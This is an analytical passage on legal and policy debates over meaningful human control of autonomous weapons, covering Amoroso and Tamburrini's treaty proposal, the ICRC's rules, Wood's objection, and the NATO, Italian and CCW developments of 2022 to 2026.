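In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design. It would allow the rest under constraints, including human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use.

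Both proposals vary the level of control with the weapon, but they differ on cases that nobody has provided for. Under the ICRC's rules, a weapon outside the two prohibitions is permissible if it respects the constraints. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's, it needs L1 or L2 until states agree on an exception. The ICRC's rules could therefore permit a predictable missile that searches a small area for empty military vehicles if a supervisor could stop it, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to choose the vehicles. They argue that their default would better restrain a state that fielded an unforeseen kind of weapon on its own authority. The ICRC's approach is less demanding for states, which do not have to negotiate a separate permission for each acceptable weapon.

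Switzerland had made a less ambitious proposal, that each state rely on strict legal reviews of its own weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that American policy already came close to their own scheme. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend sites with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. But senior officials could override the policy, so a weapon that failed a review one year might pass the next. Other states could also apply quite different criteria, and Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that exchanging good practices would make the reviews consistent.

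### The objection that strict control amounts to a ban

Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that some versions of meaningful human control (MHC) are a "ban in disguise", because requiring a person to control every individual attack would prohibit any weapon from operating autonomously, even long-accepted missile defences. He thinks control can be meaningful without anyone watching the weapon, because its users decide beforehand where, when and against what it will operate.

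Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from construction sites, or use it at night when civilian machines are idle. Some risk of a mistake would remain, as it does when a soldier throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing. The soldier still controls the grenade, and Wood thinks users also control an autonomous weapon if it carries out their intention.

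Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept the first part of this objection, since they also reject a uniform ban on autonomy, for much the same reason. They would probably answer the rest with their criticism of the Dutch approach, that a grenade explodes within seconds, whereas a Harpy may search for hours while civilians enter the area. Wood agrees that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and impact, and Amoroso and Tamburrini allow autonomy within very narrow limits. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who decides that the limits are narrow enough, since Wood trusts a competent commander acting in good faith, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree in advance.

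Their default works as a ban on autonomy for most offensive weapons until states make an exception. They say openly that the arguments for meaningful human control are largely the same as those for prohibiting autonomous weapons.

Wood's criticism of software that recommends targets is a harder problem for them. He argues that people may defer to such software so much that they no longer make real decisions, so a person who approves its suggestions can have less control than one who carefully sets the limits of an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise this danger at L3, but their default permits L2, where the program draws up the list from which a person chooses. They rely on training and understandable explanations to keep that choice real. If operators still accept whatever the program puts first, L2 would satisfy the rule without preserving the judgement it is meant to protect.

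## Military advice and treaty negotiations, 2022 to 2026

After 2021 Amoroso began working on documents meant for armed forces. He joined a NATO research group on human control of AI, and in 2023 the Italian Minister of Defence appointed him to a commission on military law. In 2025 he published an account of what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, while governments in Geneva were trying to agree on their own text. The requirements he described are less strict than those in the treaty he had proposed with Tamburrini.

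### Work for NATO and the Italian armed forces

The NATO group, HFM-330, studied how people can keep meaningful human control over AI-based systems. Lexxion names Mark Draper and Jurriaan van Diggelen as the group's chairs and Amoroso as a co-author of its report. NATO released the report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

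The group found broad agreement that future battlefields will need meaningful human control (MHC), but differing views on what that means in practice. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group sees control as part of a "socio-technical" system of people, organisations and machines, rather than as a simple attribute. A veto button, for instance, gives an operator little control if nobody has trained her to recognise the machine's mistakes.

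*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO paper that draws on the group's work, lists performance and resilience among the reasons for involving people, alongside safety, law and ethics. Amoroso and Tamburrini had instead argued from duties. The difference could matter if machines come to perform better alone, because the argument from performance would then favour less human involvement, while arguments from accountability and dignity would not.

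Amoroso is one of the academic members of the Italian commission drafting a manual of international law applicable to military operations. There is no public record that Italy has published the manual.

He also co-edited the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which extends the idea beyond weapons, and co-wrote its introduction (Abbink, Amoroso et al., 2024). Two of his co-authors, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, had proposed an influential account of MHC in 2018. They argued that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for it. The second condition resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand that decisions to kill be traceable to human intentions.

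### What existing law requires

*The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law* (Amoroso, 2025), a chapter in a Polish collection on AI and society, describes the current law and then discusses how states could improve it. An Italian article from the same year, *La disciplina dei sistemi d’arma autonomi nel diritto internazionale umanitario* (Amoroso, 2025), has the same aims and much the same outline. Amoroso wrote both without Tamburrini.

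Amoroso starts from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but review their weapons anyway. Traditionally, reviewers ask whether the weapon itself is unlawful, as a blinding laser is. But an autonomous weapon also carries out the attack, so Amoroso argues that reviewers must also ask whether it can comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. They may approve it for one setting and reject it for another.

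Amoroso thinks machines can already find objects that emit signals, as the Harpy finds radars, and recognise tanks or helicopters by their shape. They might also recognise an unambiguous gesture of surrender. But he thinks they cannot tell when a civilian has joined the fighting or when a school has become a weapons store, because that depends on context.

Proportionality is harder still, because software can estimate the damage a bomb will do to nearby buildings, but the rest is a value judgement. The usual legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would decide, which allows a range of answers. Even strong supporters of autonomous weapons concede that people should make this judgement, typically while planning the attack.

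These assessments concern the AI of 2025. Amoroso saw no concrete evidence at the time that a breakthrough was imminent, but he did not rule one out. If machines learn to interpret context reliably, more weapons will pass the review.

His argument from precaution depends less on how capable the machines are in general. Article 57 of the Protocol requires every feasible precaution, so Amoroso reasons that human involvement is a legal duty if it makes targeting more accurate. As in the joint papers, he expects people to catch errors that only machines make.

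By this reasoning, precaution would also be a reason to reduce the role of operators if they often overruled correct decisions. Amoroso accepts something close to this, since he thinks excluding machines from targeting would be as irrational as leaving it entirely to them. He also allows for systems such as Iron Dome, because the law does not require the impossible.

He concludes that autonomous attacks are lawful only under certain conditions:

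- In cities and other places where civilians and targets are close together, people must make the critical decisions during planning, and a commander must remain responsible for them.
- A weapon may attack targets that it finds during an operation only in settings such as deserts or the sea, where civilians are absent or clearly separated from the targets.
- In every setting, a person must be able to stop the weapon before it harms civilians.

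The last condition is hard to reconcile with the limit of feasibility. Nobody can stop a missile that has lost its radio link, and an army might argue that no link was feasible where the enemy jams signals. Amoroso does not say whether such an attack would be unlawful.

Operators must also know the system's limitations and have displays they can understand, so that they do not trust it too readily. He does not discuss software that recommends targets to commanders, although Wood thinks excessive trust does the most damage there.

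The treaty that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed in 2021 would demand more than this, even if states agreed to all the exceptions they suggested.

| Situation | Existing law, according to Amoroso in 2025 | The 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed enemy vehicle that the weapon finds in an empty desert | The weapon may attack if a person can stop it | A person approves the attack |
| Targets that the weapon finds in a city | Not lawful without critical human decisions during planning | A person chooses each target |
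| Incoming rockets | Human oversight as far as feasible | A person supervises and can stop the attack |

He may not have changed his mind, since one column describes the law and the other proposes changes to it. But he does not repeat the strict default of 2021. He recommends only that the level of control depend on the weapon's task, surroundings and technology.

### Why he still wants a treaty

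Amoroso finds the existing rules "reasonably satisfactory" but gives three reasons for states to negotiate new ones. Soldiers need clear rules that they can apply without complicated legal reasoning. A treaty could add rules based on shared ethical concerns, such as the ban that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2021 on weapons that target people. It could also set up lasting arrangements for monitoring, transparency and peer review.

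Of these, only the ban would change which attacks are lawful. His treatment of it suggests a shift since his 2020 monograph, where he argued from human dignity that the law already requires human agency in targeting. In 2025 dignity appears as an ethical reason for making new law. The three reasons do not include the accountability gap, which in 2017 he considered the campaign's most solid argument. He may have left it out because he chose to concentrate on international humanitarian law (IHL).

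### Italy's position

In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. Italy's reply appeared in his 2024 report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Amoroso regards the reply as the first relatively clear official statement of Italy's position.

Like the ICRC, Italy favoured a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It did not propose a ban on weapons that target people, but it wanted a person to keep the "final crucial function", its term for deciding whether to use force against a target the system has already selected. Amoroso points out that a weapon that must wait for this decision is really semi-autonomous. It would be at L3 on the scale he and Tamburrini use.

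Later Italian statements are hard to reconcile with that reply. Italy's *National report regarding UNGA Resolution 79/239* proposed regulating, not prohibiting, systems with autonomy in their critical functions if they can comply with IHL. In *Section I* (March 2026), the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament defined an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If a person must always decide whether to use force, no weapon that meets this definition could be lawful, and there would be nothing left to regulate. Either Italy has relaxed its 2024 condition or it has not yet worked out how the condition fits its definition.

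Italy has been more consistent about the form of the rules, which it wants set out in an additional protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which 39 parties to the convention and three observers supported moving to negotiations on the text then under discussion.

### The rolling text

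That text came from Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). A 2023 mandate gave the group until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument, and left open whether the instrument would be binding. In 2024 he gave delegations a draft, the "rolling text", and revised it as they commented. The General Assembly held its own consultations in New York in 2025, where states outside the CCW could take part, but Amoroso saw no major result from them.

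Amoroso was more hopeful about the rolling text, because it made delegations discuss specific wording instead of abstract principles. He thought its most noteworthy part was the requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But the May 2025 version did not explain what makes control appropriate, so people might have to approve every target or might only have to plan the attack. Amoroso suggested that the 2021 criteria could supply the missing explanation.

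The gap remained in December. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says states should limit a weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. They should also ensure that it can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or disable itself. A missile with a self-destruct timer and no radio link might satisfy this measure, even though no person could stop it. On this point, the draft is less strict than Amoroso thinks the law already is.

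The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the report had by then been "significantly watered down". A few days later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In August, the draft had still lacked a ban on weapons that target people, and the ICRC (2026) had asked for one.

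On the closing day, in den Bosch made a clarification that resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's distinction between a Brimstone salvo and a "kill box" search. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system itself selects. In the second case, the weapon still counts as autonomous. There is no evidence that he took the idea from Amoroso and Tamburrini.

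States reached consensus on the report but not on how much control people must keep over weapons. Turkey said the text does not require constant direct human control of a weapon, and Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates new rules, but his account of the result agrees with news reports.

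A clear majority of delegations initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During the last night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, they offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were removed.

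States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

In 2025 Amoroso wrote that a treaty was difficult but no longer a "pipedream". He counted 127 states in favour and 12 openly opposed, and noted that the opponents and the undecided included the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and India. He was right to expect trouble from military powers, but he warned that they might stay outside a finished treaty, as the nuclear powers have stayed outside the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. Instead, they stopped treaty negotiations from starting in the CCW, where every state has a veto. Løvold thinks that states serious about binding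 rules must now pursue them elsewhere. If they do, Amoroso's comparison with the nuclear ban will become more relevant.

### Military manuals as a second-best course

Amoroso had also suggested that, if no widely supported treaty came soon, states could write similar rules on autonomous weapons into their military manuals, preferably following the ICRC's approach. International courts treat manuals as evidence of customary law, so enough matching manuals could help create new rules and prepare the ground for a treaty. He found that only the American manual had specific provisions on autonomous weapons. Italy and Britain were updating theirs, and the Italian revision gives him a chance to try the idea.

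This course can begin without Russia's consent, which makes it more practical after November 2026. It could also bring support from states able to build the weapons, support that meaningful human control (MHC) lacked as custom in 2017. Italy and Britain have advanced armed forces, so their manuals would carry more weight.

Manuals that each defence ministry writes for itself could diverge, as Amoroso and Tamburrini expected national weapons reviews to do. States can also resist the formation of customary law. Before the GGE adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that accepting the text did not mean recognising it as settled customary law.
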